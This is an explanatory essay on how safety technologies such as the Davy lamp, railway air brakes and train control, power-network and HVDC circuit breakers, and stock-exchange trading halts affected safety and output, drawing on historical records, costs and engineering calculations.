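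The complaints continued after an explosion at Haswell colliery in County Durham killed 95 men and boys in 1844. While inspecting the mine, Michael Faraday, who had helped Davy develop the lamp, discovered that he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder near a naked candle. He and the geologist Charles Lyell recommended channels to draw off the gas, but the cost caused a political row. According to Hansard, an MP told the House of Commons in March 1845 that 3,000 Durham colliers had petitioned about fatal accidents caused by bad ventilation.

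### What the 1835 figures show

In 1835 a House of Commons committee compared deaths from explosions in the eighteen years before the lamp with those in the eighteen years after. There were 447 before and 538 after, according to Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879). These totals probably cover only the north-east, because the committee's returns from other coalfields listed another 954 deaths in 25 years.

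Upton and Roberts, a London firm with a rival lamp to sell, told the committee that Davy lamps were causing explosions. In laboratory tests, the firm's lamp was the only one of nine types that did not pass flame to the gas outside, and the committee recommended it. Five years later, no northern mine had adopted it, because it went out too easily. The committee itself attributed the extra deaths to higher output, larger workings and gassier seams.

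Poor records may account for much of the increase. Before 1814 coroners seldom held inquests on miners, and owners discouraged inquiry, so many small accidents went unrecorded. Inquests became much more common just before the lamp was introduced. The two totals differ by only 91 deaths, equivalent to about five unrecorded deaths a year in the earlier period or one explosion like Felling.

Growth in the industry also changes the comparison. Figures in Holmes's *A treatise on the coal mines of Durham and Northumberland* (1816) show that coal shipments from the Wear rose by 14 per cent between 1807 and 1815. At that pace, output would have been about 35 per cent higher in the second eighteen years than in the first. On that assumption, the recorded deaths give these results:

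| Measure | Change after the lamp |
|---|---|
| Total recorded deaths | 20% higher |
| Deaths per ton | 11% lower |
| Deaths per miner, if output per miner stayed the same | 11% lower |
| Deaths per miner, if output per miner rose by 12% | No change |

The last two rows differ because deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner. If each miner produces more coal, deaths per ton can fall even though his risk stays the same. Buddle estimated that 21,000 people worked in the Tyne and Wear collieries in 1829. On the Tyne, 71 per cent of them worked underground. If the share was similar on the Wear, explosions killed about one underground worker in 500 each year. Without a similar employment estimate for the years before 1815, we cannot tell whether that risk had fallen.

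James is more favourable to the lamp. He reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply before 1815, fell equally steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually, except in 1844. This conflicts less with the estimate in the table than it seems to, because if the fall mirrored the rise, the eighteen-year averages before and after 1815 would be similar. The lamp looks much more successful when compared with the very bad years just before it. But people tend to look for a remedy after an unusually bad run of accidents, so some of the improvement might have happened without the lamp.

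### More coal and safer miners

Murray and Silvestre found that between 1850 and 1900 the risk of a fatal mining accident fell by 50 to 75 per cent in Europe's main coal-producing countries, except Prussia. They attribute much of the fall to improved lamps and ventilation working together. Belgium, for example, made the Mueseler lamp compulsory in 1851 because it gave more light and could withstand a slight breeze. Regulation and better explosives may have helped too, so the fall does not measure the effect of lamps alone.

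Total deaths can stay level while mining becomes safer, as happened in France. Between 1885 and the early 1900s, the number of French miners rose by two-thirds and output by more than 80 per cent, but the number of deaths hardly changed. Each miner's risk of dying in an accident therefore fell by about 40 per cent, and deaths per ton by about 45 per cent.

In the north-east after 1815, the gain in coal is much clearer than the gain in safety. The reopened pits and recovered pillars show that the lamp amplified mining, although nobody measured how much of the extra coal depended on it. If a lamp halves the chance of an explosion in any given seam, but the owner moves his men to a seam twice as dangerous, the miners face the same risk as they did with candles. They also have less light to work by, while the owner gets coal he could not have reached before.

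## Train brakes, signals and automatic train control

An air brake lets a driver stop a whole train from the locomotive by changing the air pressure in a pipe that runs the length of the train. American law made it compulsory on freight trains from 1900. It probably saved many brakemen's lives, but freight trains were hardly faster in 1910 than in 1890. The brake produced only a small part of the savings that railways made in those years. Automatic train control, which stops a train when the driver ignores a signal, contributed even less. American regulators ordered it in 1922 and were letting railways remove it by 1971.

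### From hand brakes to compressed air

Before the air brake, brakemen stopped American freight trains by running along the roofs of the moving cars, jumping from one to the next and tightening each hand brake with a club for leverage. Appalachian History's *The Dying Mine Brakeman* (2007) describes how bad weather or a stuck brake could make a man lose his balance and fall to his death. The method was also slow, and a train moving at 20 miles per hour covers a third of a mile for every minute the brakemen take.

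George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869. In his first version, the straight air brake, the driver sent compressed air from the locomotive through a pipe to a cylinder under each car, and the air pushed the brakes on. If the train came apart, the air escaped and the brakes would not work.

In his *automatic* brake, full pressure in the pipe held the brakes off instead of applying them. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, explains that each car now had its own reservoir of compressed air and a *triple valve*. To stop, the driver let air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure moved the valve on each car, and air flowed from the reservoir into the brake cylinder. A broken coupling also emptied the pipe, so the brakes came on automatically.

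### The Burlington trials

The automatic brake suited short passenger trains but jolted long freight trains violently. Air left the brake pipe only at the front, so the pressure at the rear fell much later. The front cars slowed first, and the rear cars ran into them as the slack in the couplings closed.

A simplified example shows why the delay mattered. Suppose the first car slows at 0.5 m/s² and the train has 5 metres of slack in its couplings. If the last car's brakes have not yet come on, it uses up the slack after about 4.5 seconds, when it is moving 2.2 m/s (8 km/h) faster than the first. If its brakes come on after one second, the difference in speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s, and the impact has a twentieth of the energy.

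In 1886 and 1887 the Master Car-Builders' Association, which set technical standards for American railways, tested rival brakes at Burlington, Iowa. Usselman (1999) reports in *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and Pipelines of Innovation* that railways had planned to hold such trials when Westinghouse's patents expired. They wanted a freight brake that did not tie them to one supplier.

*The Burlington Brake Trials* describes tests on trains of 50 cars, half of them loaded and half empty. The makers' engineers most dreaded a downhill run of about two miles, in which the train had to pass a marked post at 20 miles per hour. Other tests split a moving train in two. In one, the driver could not hold the brakes off the front half, and the rear half ran into it and damaged two cars. In later runs the driver kept the front half moving until it was out of danger. Even a brake that comes on by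 itself can therefore cause a collision if it stops the front of a broken train first.

The trials showed that every continuous brake (one that works along the whole train) had serious problems when a driver applied it suddenly on a long train. Westinghouse responded in 1887 with the *quick-action* brake. He widened the pipe so that an emergency release of air at the front sent a shock wave down the train almost at once. He also changed the triple valve so that, when the wave reached a car, air from the pipe went straight into that car's brake cylinder instead of having to travel to the front to escape. The rear brakes came on soon enough to prevent the worst jolts.

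### Why passenger trains had air brakes first

Nearly all American passenger trains had air brakes by 1877, but fewer than 8 per cent of freight cars had them in 1889. Westinghouse had appealed directly to passengers by staging trials after a deadly accident at Revere, Massachusetts. Railway executives doubted that the brake would make travel safer but felt unable to resist the demand. Robert Harris of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad predicted in 1870 that companies would advertise the brake, and added in a letter that Usselman (1999) quotes that passengers would believe it protected them even if it did not. The brake therefore spread on passenger trains partly because it made them more acceptable to customers, regardless of its effect on their performance.

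Freight customers did not ride the trains, and the brakemen who did had less influence. Their deaths also cost the companies little. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* puts the cost of a worker's death at perhaps $200 before a 1908 liability law raised it to $2,000. In 1889 about 3.25 of every 1,000 trainmen died by falling from cars or hitting overhead obstructions. Even a brake that prevented all these deaths would have saved a railway only about 65 cents per trainman per year in compensation.

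Freight cars also moved constantly between companies, which owned more than a million of them by 1889. A car without an air pipe cuts off every car behind it from the locomotive. If half the cars have air brakes and a crew couples them in random order, the driver can use the brakes on only one car on average. Even if 90 per cent have them, the average is about nine. Crews could move the equipped cars to the front, but that took extra work. A company that bought air brakes therefore gained much less if other companies did not buy them too.

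Western railways with long mountain descents had a stronger reason to adopt air brakes on their own. The Central Pacific, Union Pacific, Santa Fe and Northern Pacific adopted them early, and common ownership helped some western companies act together. Stanford University's *Chapter 7*, a set of notes on railway history, reports that 75 to 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891. Better control reduced wear on these routes, so the brake amplified the railway even for owners who cared only about costs. But hand brakes had already made the routes usable, so the gain was smaller than a comparison with no brakes would suggest.

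Usselman notes that the historian Charles Clark argued that concern about safety on freight trains grew out of the invention of the air brake, rather than leading to it. If so, the brake helped change what people would tolerate, because campaigners could use it to show that railways could prevent deaths that had seemed part of the job.

### The 1893 law and brakemen's deaths

Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. According to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), the act required every train in interstate commerce from January 1898 to have enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control it without hand brakes. Every car also had to have automatic couplers, which lock when two cars meet. Regulators later extended the deadline to August 1900 and raised the minimum share of cars with power brakes from 50 per cent in 1903 to 75 per cent in 1905 and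 85 per cent in 1910. Because the law applied to all interstate railways at once, it gave each company more confidence that other companies' cars would work with its own.

Couplers protected trainmen from a different danger. With the old link-and-pin coupler, a man had to go between moving cars to join them. Aldrich's figures for American trainmen make it possible to separate the two kinds of death:

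| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars and overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
| Total | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Between 1889 and 1901, the death rate from braking fell by 38 per cent and the rate from coupling by 55 per cent. Couplers also prevented many injuries. By McDonald's figures, about 49 of every 1,000 trainmen were hurt while coupling cars in 1893, compared with 11 in 1908.

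The law does not explain all of the fall in braking deaths. Two-thirds of the fall had happened by 1895, five years before the final deadline. Some railways were already buying air brakes, and the depression of the mid-1890s probably helped, since Aldrich finds that accidents tended to rise when railways were busiest. The death rate from other causes was 28 per cent higher in 1901 than in 1889, so the overall death rate fell by only 14 per cent. Over the same period, the death rate among British trainmen fell by 48 per cent, although most British goods trains still had no continuous brakes, so railways could also make the work safer in other ways.

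Historians disagree about how much legal compulsion mattered. Aldrich says that railways began buying the new equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety, and that the first federal accident statistics sped this up in 1889 and 1890, before Congress acted. *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and Pipelines of Innovation*, however, reports that most railways did not put air brakes on freight cars until Congress forced them to. The low share of equipped cars in 1889 and the railways' requests for more time support the second view, except on the mountain lines.

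### What the air brake added to freight transport

Freight managers generally did not use better brakes to run faster trains. Usselman reports that in the late nineteenth century they wanted trains to run as slowly as possible, even if that meant buying more cars, because slow, regular traffic was easier to manage and caused fewer accidents.

The economic historian Albert Fishlow, whose work Usselman discusses, found little change in average speeds between about 1890 and 1910. Pennsylvania railways reported freight speeds of 12 to 18 miles per hour in 1888, while the measured national average in 1920 was 10.3. These records are rough, but they show no sign that the brake made freight trains much faster.

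Fishlow then estimated how much more it would have cost to carry the traffic of 1910 with the technology of 1870. He assumed that without air brakes and automatic couplers, trains would have run a third slower, which he considered generous to the new devices. Slower trains would have needed $4.9 million more in rolling-stock costs and $113.7 million more in wages, but would have saved $42 million in fuel. The net cost comes to about $77 million, far less than the savings from other improvements:

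| Improvement | Estimated saving in 1910 |
|---|---|
| Steel rails in place of iron | $479 million |
| More powerful locomotives, beyond the gain from steel rails | $420 million |
| Larger freight cars | $329 million |
| Air brakes and automatic couplers together | $77 million |

Brakes and couplers therefore account for about 6 per cent of the total, and the brake alone must account for less. Steel rails lasted more than ten times as long as iron ones and could carry heavier locomotives. Trains were also getting heavier well before most freight cars had air brakes, because a railway could add cars by hiring more brakemen.

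Usselman rightly objects that managers in the 1880s did not know how much the brake would save, so Fishlow's figures cannot fully explain why they waited, though this does not make the saving larger. A bigger uncertainty is whether hand brakes could have handled the trains of 1910, even at two-thirds of the speed. Fishlow also accepted that the great growth in train size after 1910 might have depended on earlier improvements in brakes and couplers.

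The air brake was worth much more to later railways than to those of 1910, though the later gains also depended on better locomotives, cars and track. A federal study in 1924 led to tests at Purdue University and an improved air brake. From 1935, the railways' association required the improved brake on cars exchanged between companies. In July 2023, researchers tested a train of 228 cars on a journey of about 1,300 miles over plains and mountains. Federal Railroad Administration (2024) reports that the train was just over 14,000 feet long and pulled about 31,300 tons, with locomotives spread along its length. Stopping such a train with brakemen on the roofs would be impractical.

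### Armagh and the block system

Britain made continuous brakes compulsory on passenger trains after a disaster that an automatic brake would have prevented. Engineers had compared several such brakes long before, in trials for a royal commission. *The Newark Brake Trials* describes some seventy runs over six days, testing eight brakes on trains of a locomotive and thirteen cars. Railway companies remained free to choose their brakes, and some chose ones that were not automatic.

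On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying Sunday-school children stalled on a hill near Armagh in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the locomotive could take the front ones ahead. The train's vacuum brake worked only on carriages connected to the locomotive, so uncoupling the rear ones released their brakes. They rolled down the hill into a following train, and about 80 people died.

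Block signalling would also have prevented the collision. It divides a line into sections and normally keeps a train out of a section until the train ahead has left it. The railway at Armagh had instead separated trains by time, which gave no protection if the first train stopped. That summer Parliament passed an act that let the government require block signalling, automatic continuous brakes on passenger trains, and interlocking, which stops a signalman from setting points and signals that conflict.

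The companies had to pay for the brakes, the signal boxes and the signalmen. A quiet branch line needed much of the same equipment as a busy one, so its cost per passenger could be far higher. The block system could also limit how many trains a line carried. A section of length *L* can pass at most *v*/*L* trains an hour at speed *v*, ignoring train length and the time signalmen need. With three-mile sections and trains at 30 miles per hour, the limit is ten an hour. Halving the section length doubles the limit but requires about twice as many signal boxes.

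Automatic signals made short sections of track cheaper because an electric circuit detected the train and changed the signal, so a company did not need a signalman at every section. Usselman (1999) found that American railways bought these signals mainly for their most congested lines, where running trains closer together could save the cost of laying another track. On those lines, the signals reduced the risk of collision and also let more trains through.

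### Automatic train control

Signals prevent collisions only if drivers obey them. Time's *Train Control* describes a 1920s system in which coils under the locomotive picked up signals from the rails and showed the driver the state of the line ahead. If he was ill or ignored the warning, the equipment shut off the power and applied the brakes.

In June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, ordered 49 companies to install automatic train control on busy lines. It gave similar orders to another 47 in January 1924. *Eliminating the Engineer*, a 1925 newspaper report, put the cost at $20 million for 45 railways and at more than $5 million for the New York Central. The commission wanted about 7,700 miles of track equipped by January 1926, so the $20 million came to roughly $2,600 a mile.

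The orders may also have delayed more useful equipment. According to The New Zealand Railways Magazine's *Twenty Years of Automatic Signalling* (1929), American railways added 5,127 miles of automatic signalling in 1927 but only 3,121 in 1928. The article attributes the drop to uncertainty about what the commission would require next. The commission then decided that its orders had done enough to develop train control, and companies returned to their signalling plans. The Texas and Pacific had put signals on 567 miles of line in six months to relieve congestion. The article also credits signals with a 4 per cent rise in freight train speed in 1928, but it is a defence of automatic signalling and doesn't separate the effect of signals from that of better locomotives.

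Train control sometimes failed. The Chicago and North Western was an early user of it, on its line between Boone and Council Bluffs, Iowa. In October 1942 one of the railway's freight trains and an express mail train collided near Council Bluffs, injuring 11 people. Interstate Commerce Commission (1943) blamed a train control system that had not worked as intended, along with operating rules that the railway had not enforced and staff had not obeyed.

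By 1971 federal regulators were letting railways remove the automatic train stops of the 1920s. Railway System Controls' *PC Can Remove Train Stop on 1720.7 Road Miles* (1971) reports the Penn Central decision and mentions similar rulings for three other companies. The arguments for removal were that the equipment was obsolete and worn out, and that lines with it had been no safer than lines without it.

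The safety comparison is weaker than it appears because the commission had chosen busy lines, where collisions were probably already more likely. If those lines were no more dangerous than quiet ones, the equipment may have reduced the risk. But railways had since added radios, centralised traffic control and detectors for overheated bearings, so the old train stops had fewer accidents left to prevent.

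Train control allowed higher speeds on some lines. In 1947 the Interstate Commerce Commission limited trains to 79 miles per hour unless the line had automatic train control, automatic train stops or signals inside the cab. However, some of the gain in speed came from exemption from the commission's own limit, so it does not measure how much the equipment improved the railway.

### Positive train control and the cost of rare accidents

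In October 2008, a month after a head-on collision killed 25 people at Chatsworth, California, Congress required railways to install *positive train control*. This system tracks a train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a stop signal or break certain speed limits. *A Brief Overview of Legislation and Regulation Leading to Positive Train Control* reports that the requirement covered nearly 58,000 route miles. Railways were running the system on all the required lines by the end of 2020.

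Federal regulators estimated in 2010 that positive train control would cost roughly $10 billion to $13 billion over twenty years, about twenty times its expected safety benefits of less than $700 million. Most freight railways added it to their existing signals, so trains still had to keep the spacing those signals set, although some supporters had hoped it would let trains run closer together. It can even reduce capacity slightly if the computer brakes earlier than a skilled driver would.

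The air brake did better than train control mainly because drivers use it on every trip. It replaced dangerous manual work and gave them more control on every descent. Train control takes over only when a driver makes a mistake, so it is useful mostly for preventing rare accidents. It also arrived after signals and better brakes had prevented many of the collisions it was meant to stop. The Northern Pacific had a commercial reason to put air brakes on most of its freight cars before any federal law required them. The big American freight railways did not install positive train control across their main lines until Congress required it.

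## Circuit breakers in power networks and stock exchanges

An electrical circuit breaker is a switch that cuts off the current when a fault makes it dangerously large. Since 1988 American stock exchanges have used the same name for a rule that stops trading after a steep fall in prices. Electrical breakers made large power networks practical. High-voltage direct-current lines had no adequate breaker for decades, and most remained separate links between two points. The evidence on trading halts is mixed, because traders can anticipate a halt and sell before it starts.

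### Short circuits, arcs and alternating current

A short circuit occurs when damage gives electric current an easy path around the equipment it should supply. A 230-volt supply drives 10 amps through a heater with a resistance of 23 ohms. If a fault cuts the resistance to 0.1 ohms, the current rises to 2,300 amps. Heating in the wires is proportional to the square of the current, so they heat up about 53,000 times as fast.

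Such a current continues at first when a switch opens, because the gas between the separating metal contacts becomes hot enough to conduct electricity and forms a glowing *arc*. At high voltage the arc can sustain itself and destroy the switch.

Alternating current makes the arc much easier to put out. In a 50-hertz network the current reverses direction 100 times a second and passes through zero each time, as Jovcic, Tang and Pang explain in *Adopting Circuit Breakers for High Voltage DC networks*. At each zero, nothing heats the arc for a moment. If the contacts are far enough apart and the breaker has cooled the gas, the arc does not restart. Modern alternating-current breakers can interrupt very large currents in this way within 20 to 60 milliseconds. A fuse also cuts off a fault, but someone then has to replace it, whereas an operator can close a breaker again.

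### Why a growing network needs stronger breakers

Engineers measure how severe a short circuit could be at a given place by its *fault level*, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). A generator's *impedance*, its internal opposition to alternating current, limits the fault level. An impedance of 10 per cent means that a tenth of the normal voltage would drive the full rated current through a short circuit at the generator's terminals. The full voltage therefore drives ten times the rated current. For a generator with rating *S* and impedance *z*,

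fault level = *S*/*z*

so a 100 MVA generator with 10 per cent impedance can feed a fault of 1,000 MVA. In a three-phase network, dividing the fault level by √3 times the voltage gives the current that the breaker has to interrupt:

| Generators (100 MVA each, 10% impedance) | Fault level | Fault current at 33 kV | Fault current at 132 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 MVA | 17.5 kA | 4.4 kA |
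| Two in parallel | 2,000 MVA | 35.0 kA | 8.7 kA |
| Two, the second connected through another 10% impedance | 1,500 MVA | 26.2 kA | 6.6 kA |

When a power company adds a second generator of the same size, the fault level doubles. Every nearby breaker must then be able to interrupt the higher current, including those bought when the company had only one generator. A breaker that is too weak may fail to put out the arc, and the fault continues. Connecting two towns so that they can share spare generators can therefore force a company to replace breakers in both.

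Engineers have other ways to keep fault currents down. They can add impedance between two parts of a network, as in the last row of the table, but this makes the voltage harder to keep steady. They can raise the voltage, which cuts the current for the same fault level, but this requires more insulation and transformers. With weaker breakers, networks could still have grown, but engineers would have had to divide them into more loosely connected parts. The breaker's contribution is therefore how much better a closely connected network works than one divided in this way.

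Breakers and networks grew together, so their history does not show how much each depended on the other. Engineers first built high-voltage switchgear at the end of the nineteenth century to operate motors and other machines. From the 1950s, manufacturers developed breakers that quench the electric arc with sulphur hexafluoride gas. Networks of up to 800 kV now use these breakers, and some switchgear works at 1,100 kV.

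In a presentation on the Scottish transmission network, Brozio (2023) reported that standard breaker ratings were insufficient in a growing number of cases. One reason is that a fault current usually starts with a one-sided offset, which can take longer to die away than the international standard assumes. While it lasts, the offset makes some of the current's peaks larger and changes the time at which the current reaches zero. The standard assumes a time constant of 45 milliseconds, but the Scottish figure is 135 milliseconds for some faults fed through transformers at 33 kV. After 50 milliseconds, the offset would have fallen to 33 per cent of its starting size under the standard assumption but only to 69 per cent in the Scottish case. A breaker that passed the standard test might therefore fail there, even if the alternating part of the fault current were no larger.

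### Why direct-current lines stayed separate

Direct current (DC) loses less power over long distances than alternating current (AC), and it is needed for undersea cables longer than roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, where AC becomes impractical. Power companies have used high-voltage DC since 1954, with a converter at each end of the line to connect it to the ordinary AC network. The vast majority of these systems still consist of a single line with two converters, which Jovcic and colleagues attribute mainly to the lack of a suitable DC breaker.

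A steady direct current never passes through zero, so there is no point at which the arc would naturally go out. The current also rises very quickly after a fault, at a rate roughly equal to the voltage divided by the *inductance*, which measures how strongly the circuit resists a change in current. Engineers add a large coil called a reactor to raise the inductance and slow the rise.

Callavik, Blomberg and colleagues (2013), in *Breakthrough!*, give the example of a 320 kV network with a 0.1 henry reactor. At a voltage 10 per cent above normal, the current rises by about 3.5 kA every millisecond. If the line normally carries 2 kA and the breaker acts in 2 milliseconds, the breaker has to interrupt about 9 kA. A breaker that took 20 milliseconds would have to interrupt up to about 70 kA, unless something else limited the current.

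Faults must also be cleared quickly because converters typically shut down to protect themselves when the current reaches about twice its rated value or the voltage falls below 80 per cent of normal. A fault on one line can therefore shut down stations on other lines that have no fault. Callavik and colleagues estimate that a breaker usually has to clear a fault within 5 milliseconds to avoid affecting converters as far as 200 kilometres away.

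Direct current does not fall to zero by itself, so a DC breaker has to force it down by inserting a voltage larger than the network's own. In an example from Jovcic and colleagues, the breaker inserts 600 kV into a 400 kV network, which leaves 200 kV to reduce the current. Devices called surge arresters absorb the energy as heat. For the same peak current of 15 kA, shortening the breaker's operating time from 8 milliseconds to 2 reduces the reactor it needs from 0.24 henries to a third of that, and the energy it has to absorb from 83 megajoules to 21.

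### The hybrid breaker and China's networks

Before 2012, engineers had to choose between two unsatisfactory designs. Mechanical switches wasted almost no power but were too slow. Semiconductor switches were fast enough, but the line current flowed through them constantly, which typically wasted power equal to 30 per cent of a converter station's losses.

In 2012 the engineering company ABB announced a *hybrid* breaker that combined mechanical and semiconductor switches. In normal operation the current flows through a bypass containing a small semiconductor switch and a fast mechanical one. When a fault occurs, the small switch diverts the current into a much larger set of semiconductors. The mechanical switch then opens in about 2 milliseconds, without an arc because it carries no current. The larger set of semiconductors then switches off, and the current passes into surge arresters, which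 bring it to zero. With the bypass, the breaker loses only about 0.01 per cent of the transmitted power.

Callavik and colleagues at ABB wrote that the breaker removed "a major obstacle" to DC networks. They had interrupted 9 kA in tests, but only with a single 80 kV section that worked in one direction. A breaker for a 320 kV line would need several such sections in series, and ABB had not yet tried one on a real transmission line.

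China built DC networks without DC breakers. The three-station network at Nan'ao began operating at the end of 2013 and the five-station network in the Zhoushan islands in 2014. When a fault occurred, operators relied on slower breakers on the AC side, which made it harder to isolate the damaged part and restore the rest. They added a hybrid breaker at Zhoushan in 2016 and three mechanical breakers at Nan'ao in 2017. In tests, the Nan'ao type interrupted 9.2 kA in 3.9 milliseconds, so improved mechanical switches had also become fast enough.

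These two networks are evidence that DC lines can be joined without a DC breaker. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) describes how operators can instead reduce the power in the whole network to zero, disconnect the damaged part and restart the rest. This is acceptable if the network carries little power. If it carries several gigawatts, the surrounding AC network may lose more supply at once than it can replace. Engineers can also divide the DC network into zones and put breakers only between them, but *Shortlisting Protection Configurations for HVDC Grids and Electrical Energy Hubs* (2025) explains that keeping the AC frequency stable limits the size of each zone. DC breakers therefore allow a joined network to carry more power safely, though small networks can do without them.

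China's network at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, is the clearest example of that gain. It began operating in June 2020 and cost up to 12.5 billion yuan ($1.77 billion), according to CCPIT's *Zhangbei grid starts operations* (2020). Its four stations form a ring that carries wind power towards Beijing at 500 kV. The largest stations handle 3,000 MW each, compared with 400 MW for the largest at Zhoushan. Because lightning can cause frequent faults on the overhead lines and the chosen converters cannot block a DC fault by themselves, the designers put a breaker at both ends of every line. Before the network opened, engineers from Tsinghua University (2020) and their industrial partner tested one of these breakers by deliberately causing a short circuit.

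Jovcic and colleagues write that a workable breaker made networks of this kind feasible. Two of the three worked for China's State Grid company or its research institute, so they had an interest in the technology, but the network's design supports their claim. With those converters and overhead lines, a network without DC breakers would have had to shut down whenever lightning caused a fault. A different type of converter can block the current itself, but it costs more and wastes more power, so the breaker's advantage is best judged against that design.

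### Why other countries did not follow quickly

By August 2022 the world had 20 high-voltage DC breakers in three networks, all in China, according to CIGRE's *Design, test and application of HVDC circuit breaker*. So no European network had used the invention a decade after ABB announced it. Hitachi Energy (2026) describes the Caithness–Moray–Shetland link in Scotland, a DC network with more than two stations, as Europe's first of its type. It can carry 1,200 MW and works without DC breakers.

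A British project called Network-DC has compared the costs of building offshore wind connections with and without DC circuit breakers. Without them, a single fault at a shared switching station could disconnect several wind farms. The alternatives to breakers are building more separate connections to the shore or paying other power stations to stand by. *SIF R1 Beta*, a description of the project by the national system operator, NESO, estimates that breakers at one planned station at Peterhead would save about £350 million over 35 years compared with separate connections. Standby power would cost about £1.2 billion more than separate connections.

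These estimates come from people who want funding to develop DC breakers. Even so, they help explain why companies have not rushed to buy the breakers, because only about £3.5 million of the benefit arrives in the first ten years. Manufacturers hesitate to invest before they know what customers will order, while customers cannot specify a product that nobody has built for their market. Chinese experience is only partly useful, since NESO notes that it comes mostly from overhead lines and Britain needs breakers for undersea cables.

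Shortages and politics have caused further delays. Mahmood, Foote and Wilcox (2024), in *Beta Phase*, report that Siemens declined to bid for the project because it did not have enough engineers, and that another manufacturer's bidding team was already busy with converter stations. Buying from a Chinese company would require a discussion with the government about safeguards. Early simulations also suggested that keeping the converters in healthy areas running might require reactors so large that they could destabilise the DC network. In June 2025 Ofgem's *Strategic Innovation Fund* (2025) postponed the end of the project from September 2026 to September 2027.

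Equipment from different manufacturers must also work together. A breaker cannot ensure this, because a DC network needs compatible controls even when no fault occurs. In April 2025, SSEN Transmission's *World-first technology to unlock full power of HVDC power systems* announced progress on this problem in a project with GE Vernova and Mitsubishi Electric.

Germany has the firmest European plans. *Multiterminal hubs* (Stemme, December 2024) gives a timetable for three switching stations with 525 kV breakers, the first in 2030 and the last in 2033. THOST's *New power turnstiles for northern Germany* gives 2034 as the completion date for all three. *A hybrid HVDC breaker for 525 kV DC switching station applications* (2026) describes a design that can interrupt 25 kA in under 3 milliseconds and names one of the German stations as a possible first site. In June 2026 Hitachi Energy launched a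 commercial system for DC faults at up to 525 kV.

DC breakers have amplified power transmission where engineers wanted large joined networks and were ready to build them. ABB was probably right that the lack of a breaker was a major obstacle to such networks, but few followed in the decade after it became available. That long gap also makes it hard to credit the breaker with everything a future European network might achieve.

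### Trading halts and the magnet effect

On 19 October 1987, known as Black Monday, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by more than 20 per cent. Regulators and exchanges then agreed to pause trading after very large falls, and the first rule took effect in 1988. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators around the world designed such rules largely by intuition and trial and error.

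A trading halt is meant to give people time to find out what is happening. Brokers can contact their clients, take new instructions and collect *margin*, the money customers must deposit to cover possible losses. But investors cannot sell during the halt, and the price may be much lower when trading resumes. If the market has fallen by 6 per cent and a halt at 7 per cent looks likely, it may be sensible to sell at once. When many investors do this, they push the market down to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

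A simple calculation shows how the effect can feed on itself. Suppose that bad news alone gives a probability *P*₀ of a halt this afternoon. Suppose also that for each percentage point of probability that traders expect, their extra selling adds *k* points to the true probability. If they estimate it correctly, the final probability is

*P* = *P*₀/(1 − *k*)

If *P*₀ is 20 per cent and *k* is 0.5, the probability of a halt doubles to 40 per cent. But if traders expect a halt to stop a panic, they may be more willing to hold on to their shares, which makes *k* negative. With *k* at −0.5, the probability falls to about 13 per cent. Much of the disagreement about trading halts is about the sign and size of *k*.

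*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a trading halt. Investors in the model trade partly to share risk, which lets someone who can no longer bear a possible loss pass it to someone who can. During a halt they must keep whatever they hold, so they want fewer shares as the price nears the level that triggers one. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which makes it more volatile and brings the halt closer. In an earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), where investors trade to share risk, circuit breakers also generally lower share prices.

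In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the economists write that a halt can make investors in their published model better or worse off overall, depending on how much they trade to share risk and how much out of irrational speculation. Stopping risk-sharing trades deprives people of protection they need, while stopping speculative trades can save them from their own mistakes.

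Chen and colleagues tested the model on trades from 2013 to 2020 in a heavily traded contract that follows the S&P 500. As the market came closer to the threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and people traded more. The rise in volatility also accelerated near the threshold. These results fit the magnet effect, but the market only comes close to the threshold on days when it has already fallen a long way. Bad news can make prices volatile on such days even without a circuit breaker, and the economists had no identical market without one for comparison.

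### China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

China introduced a market-wide trading halt in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. Its first threshold was 5 per cent. The market reached it on two of the first four trading days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities quickly abolished the rule.

The threshold was low for such a volatile market. If daily price changes followed a normal distribution, a fall of 5 per cent would happen about once in 125 years with a standard deviation of 1.25 per cent, but about once in 44 trading days with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent. Large falls are much more common in real markets than a normal distribution predicts, but the comparison shows why a threshold that is harmless in one country can be disruptive in another. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that China should have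 a wider limit than the United States, though it chose a narrower one.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market. Prices took longer to reflect new information, and volatility and speculation increased. Individual investors dominate Chinese trading, so the results may not apply to markets dominated by large institutions. Two halts in one week are also too few to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the bad news that triggered it.

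The American rule halted trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, on 27 October 1997. In March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, it halted trading four times in ten days. Together, these halts stopped trading for one hour, so the direct constraint was small. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data as prices approached the threshold, and thinks the market would probably have coped without the halts. However, orderly trading before a halt does not show how people would have traded if the exchange had stayed open.

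### The case for halts

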